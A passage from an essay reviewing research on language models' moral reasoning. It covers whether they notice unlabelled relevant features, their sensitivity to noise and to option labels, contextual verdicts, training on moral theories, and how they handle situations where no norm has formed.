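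For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 new stories, removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. In one, a man called Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The irrelevant details include the warm weather, a passing train and Ethan's slim, tall build. Three thin children in threadbare clothes try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and describes what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to tell anyone else. The word "neglect" never appears, so readers have to work out that the children may need help.

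Kilov and colleagues turned the comparisons into a score β for each model, with the non-experts at 0. According to their statistical model, a judge prefers a given model's answer to a non-expert's with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

For the lists of relevant features, the published scores imply these percentages:

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
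| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

No model did significantly worse than the non-experts on any question about the published stories. On the new stories, three models did worse at identifying relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighting them. But none differed clearly from the non-experts in explaining why the features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. The models' main weakness seems to have been identifying relevant features, at least in these stories.

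Kilov and colleagues used only the best of several human answers to each story, so the models were compared with something better than a typical non-expert answer. They did this in both experiments, so it alone cannot explain the reversal. But the experiments also differed in their stories, writers and judges. The models may have done worse because the stories were new to them, because the relevant features were harder to find, or because these 12 stories happened to be difficult. Professional philosophers did no better than the non-experts on the new stories, perhaps because philosophical training doesn't help with such cases or because the judges could not recognise a better answer.

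Models may also have learned from ordinary text that writers mention details for a reason. In another of the new stories, a dying grandmother has blue hair. In most fiction, it would be reasonable to assume that the blue hair is significant. The same assumption would be misleading in a long email thread or a camera recording, where most details don't matter.

### Benchmarks that point out what matters

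The reversal suggests that many benchmarks do part of the work for the model. Roughly,

chance of judging correctly = chance of noticing the relevant facts × chance of judging correctly once one has noticed them

A benchmark that points out the relevant facts tests a model's judgment but not its ability to notice those facts. Suppose a model notices the relevant facts in 70% of cases and judges 95% of those cases correctly. It would score 95% on the benchmark but about 67% in use, not counting lucky guesses.

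Most existing tests point out the details that matter. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral abilities and found only one that gave models a raw stream of information from which to extract the relevant details. The 555 everyday scenarios also point out what matters, since "reading in church" names only a behaviour and a place. The models' success on these scenarios shows that they knew many norms, but not that they would notice when one applied.

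Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, isolated the effect of noise better by giving models the same cases with and without it. GPT-5.4 wrote 1,000 moral cases. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the relevant features of each case, then did so again after the researchers added irrelevant details to the case or put a short emotional story or an unrelated chat before it.

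To compare two lists, the researchers used another model to measure how similar the features were in meaning. They matched each feature with the most similar one in the other list and averaged the scores. The lists with and without noise had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, while lists for unrelated cases scored 0.57 to 0.69. A model with only half a billion parameters scored about that low under several kinds of noise, so the method can detect at least severe failures. Noise often changed how many features the larger models listed, but apparently not their general content.

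This is encouraging, but an average can hide the loss of the one feature that decides a case. If four of a list's five features each have a match of 0.90 in the other list and the fifth has only the 0.61 typical of unrelated cases, the average is still 0.84. The test also favoured cases with strong moral vocabulary, whereas the stories in the 2025 experiment had little. Current models may be good at ignoring a passing train and still miss neglect that the text doesn't name. The researchers also point out that a model giving the same generic answer every time would get a perfect score.

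A model could also list the same considerations and reach a different verdict. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites work from the same year in which irrelevant emotional passages shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The 2026 test of noise used passages from that work, but the models were not asked for verdicts.

### When labels change the verdict

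Even the labels on the options can affect a model's answer to a moral dilemma. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave models dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and one of two groups of people will die. Each dilemma combined several features, such as the people's ages, their number, and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers changed the labels, order and punctuation without changing the question.

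Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in this part of the study, changed 20% of its answers when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". It gave the same answer in all 16 versions for only 13% of the dilemmas. It did much better when one option killed people and the other killed nobody, choosing correctly 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters. For 65% of these dilemmas, it gave the same answer in every version.

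Oh and Demberg conclude that the models could not reason about such dilemmas. That may be too strong, because small influences matter more when a decision is close. Suppose a model chooses option A whenever

d + b > 0

where d is how much better it considers A than B, and b is a bias towards the label "A". If d is large, the bias makes no difference, but if d is near zero, it decides the answer. People's choices between similar options can also depend on trivial things. The models in the study are old, too, and current ones may be less sensitive to labels. But the result does identify a risk in rare situations. A model that has learned little about some combination of features will tend to have a small d, so it may give a confident verdict that depends mostly on the format.

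Oh and Demberg also found that a bias toward the first option can look like a moral preference. In the data from an earlier study, the first option saved the larger group about three times in four. A model that usually picked the first option would therefore have appeared to favor saving more lives.

### One act in fifty contexts

Dancy claims that a fact can count for an act in one context and against it in another, which suggests a different test that keeps the act the same and varies everything else. For *Morality is Contextual* (2025), Morlat, Nahon and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios for each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying for personal gain, stealing, and illegal protest. They asked 101 people whether they blamed the act, supported it or were neutral, and collected about 17 judgements per scenario. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger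 who is walking towards his barn at night; 59% supported the farmer and 18% blamed him.

Morlat and colleagues then built COMETH, a system that groups the contexts of an act by how people's verdicts divided. It uses a language model to describe what the contexts in each group have in common, such as "explicit consent" in cases of euthanasia. It then learns a weight for each of these features and uses the weights to predict which group a scenario belongs to. COMETH matched the most common human verdict about 60% of the time. When asked directly, the same three language models matched it about 30% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three answers.

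The comparison favours COMETH, because Morlat and colleagues gave it human verdicts on the same six acts. The direct results also depended heavily on the prompt. One small model scored from 41% to 64%, and with its best prompt it did about as well as COMETH. The models are small or mid-sized, so the study doesn't show that current leading models would do badly.

The results suggest that context affects verdicts in patterns a learner can use, as generalists in the debate about particularism would expect. But the system still had trouble reading the situations. One of the features it recorded for the farmer's case was "armed attacker", although the scenario describes only a stranger walking towards the barn. Its prediction was correct anyway, which is another reason not to rely on verdicts alone.

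### Evidence that models can extend what they know

Other experiments are more encouraging. In *MoralReason* (2026), An and Du trained a model with 4 billion parameters to judge dilemmas by one of three moral theories. Utilitarianism favours the act with the best outcome, deontology is based on duties and prohibitions, and virtue ethics favours what a person of good character would do. The training used 119 dilemmas and rewarded the model for choosing the act that the theory favours, with a smaller reward for using the theory's vocabulary. An and Du then tested the model on 50 new dilemmas without naming the theory.

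Training raised the score for utilitarianism from 0.21 to 0.96 and the score for deontology from 0.21 to 0.66. Training on virtue ethics did not improve the score, possibly because the model already tended to answer that way, scoring 0.59 before training. So the model could apply at least two of the theories to cases that were not in its training.

The sizes of these gains are hard to interpret. An and Du calculated each score from s, which is roughly how often the model chose the acts that a theory favours:

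score for theory f = e^(s_f/τ) / (sum of e^(s/τ) over all three theories)

A small τ exaggerates differences. With τ at 0.1, a model that followed one theory 70% of the time and the other two 40% of the time would score 0.91 for the first theory. An and Du also reported each model's best score on the test dilemmas during training, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on fresh cases. The new dilemmas came from the same dataset as the old ones, so they were unfamiliar but probably not unusual. Utilitarianism is also easy to state in a sentence, which nobody has managed to do for everyday norms.

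Zhu and Lazar defend models against a different criticism, that their answers to dilemmas leave out points a good analysis should cover. On a benchmark called MoReBench, leading models' answers covered only about 60% to 75% of the points philosophers had listed for each dilemma. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write such lists themselves, the lists by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 covered 89% and 88% of the philosophers' points. Many of the philosophers' points were also stricter than the benchmark's instructions allowed. After Zhu and Lazar had language models rewrite 44% of the points in more general terms, the average score for answers rose from 71% to 89%.

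This is fairly good evidence that models can list the considerations that tend to matter in a dilemma, and that the benchmark had underestimated them. It is weaker evidence about rare cases. A model with only 3 billion parameters covered 81% of the philosophers' points when it wrote a list, so a long list of general considerations may be enough to match most of them. The philosophers also listed certain specific consequences more often than the models did, such as effects on someone's career or on an institution, and a rare case may depend on a detail like that. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write good lists and still fail in a messier setting where it has to work out for itself what matters.

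### Whether reasoning can make up for missing examples

In the deli example, someone could work out the exception without having seen it before. Language models can also reason before they answer, which sometimes helps with exceptions. Jin and colleagues prompted a 2022 model to reason in steps, following contractualist theory. It scored 6.2 F1 points higher on MoralExceptQA than the best existing model. According to MINT Lab's research overview, *Language Model Moral Competence*, a later method that combined GPT-4 with features taken from moral psychology scored 84 out of 100, about 20 points above the previous best.

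Other kinds of reasoning have helped less or lowered accuracy. MINT Lab also describes a 2023 experiment with a different set of moral questions. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 4%, while asking the model to imagine how things could have been different raised it by 9% to 16%. Newer models have had much more training in reasoning than these, but the results suggest that reasoning helps more when its steps direct attention to the right features, such as a rule's purpose and who would be harmed.

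Reasoning is most useful for exceptions and new combinations because it can connect facts that a model has learned separately, but it cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. To imagine a negotiation, for example, a model has to estimate how much each person would gain or lose, and those estimates come largely from text. If stories have taught it that people punish more readily than they really do, the people in its imagined negotiation will punish too readily.

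Such errors do little harm when a case is clear. In the deli example, a model could underestimate how bad waiting is for the diabetic customer by a factor of 100 and still reach the right answer, because the exception would be worth 1.2 seconds per visit to each customer and take about half a second. Many exceptions are less clear. In the big splash example, 32% of people supported the child, so a small misjudgement of how much the art or the fun mattered could change a model's answer.

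Reasoning also has to start from the right facts. A model could reason at length about whether the home in Ethan's story suits a cat and still overlook the children's condition. It might help to instruct models to look for anyone who might be harmed, even if nobody has asked about them. Researchers could test this by giving the same model stories like Ethan's with and without that instruction.

### Situations without a norm

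If people have not yet settled on a norm for a situation, a model has no definite answer to predict about what they consider acceptable. For example, people may not have agreed on what to do when a dinner guest wears glasses that can film. Some guests may want the glasses off, others may not mind, and the wearer may need them to see.

Strimling and colleagues could treat ratings of everyday behaviour as estimates of a shared standard. Where no such standard exists, a survey would still produce an average rating, but it would reflect people's first impressions. Those impressions may depend on the wording of the question and change once people have experienced the situation or heard what others think.

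Some new norms also depend on what other people happen to do. Keeping such glasses on looks suspicious if nearly every other guest takes them off at the door, but goes unnoticed if nearly everyone keeps them on. If each guest wants to do what most others do, the share who take them off will grow when it is above half and shrink when it is below, so either custom could become universal. When the share is near half, a few early choices could decide which custom wins, so even someone who knew everyone's tastes perfectly could not predict the future norm.

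A learner may still be able to predict part of the answer. If the Moral Flavours Model is right, norms partly follow from the concerns a behaviour raises, and filming at dinner raises concerns about consent and privacy. The learner could reasonably predict that secret filming will be unacceptable almost everywhere. It would have much less basis to predict whether guests will have to take the glasses off or only cover the lens.

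Levine and colleagues think that new situations involving many people may call for actual negotiation, such as a citizens' assembly, in which a representative sample of the public discusses a question and recommends a policy. At a dinner party, the host could just ask. A model could suggest terms that everyone might accept, such as covering the lens, which protects the other guests and lets the wearer see. It can do this without claiming to know the norm.

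People may still disagree after discussion. Snoswell and colleagues argue that when people can reasonably disagree, there is often no single correct moral answer to test against. Yet 52 of the 69 evaluations they surveyed compared models' answers with a reference answer. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, and only 3 tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. Models may be fairly good at this last task. In the 2025 experiments by Kilov and colleagues, four of the six models were better than non-experts at naming what further information they would need about the published stories, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was also better on the new ones.

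A model's advice could also affect which norm develops. If a widely used assistant told everyone to take camera glasses off at the door, enough people might do so to make it the custom. The results of a later survey would then match the assistant's advice, even though no norm existed when it first gave that advice.
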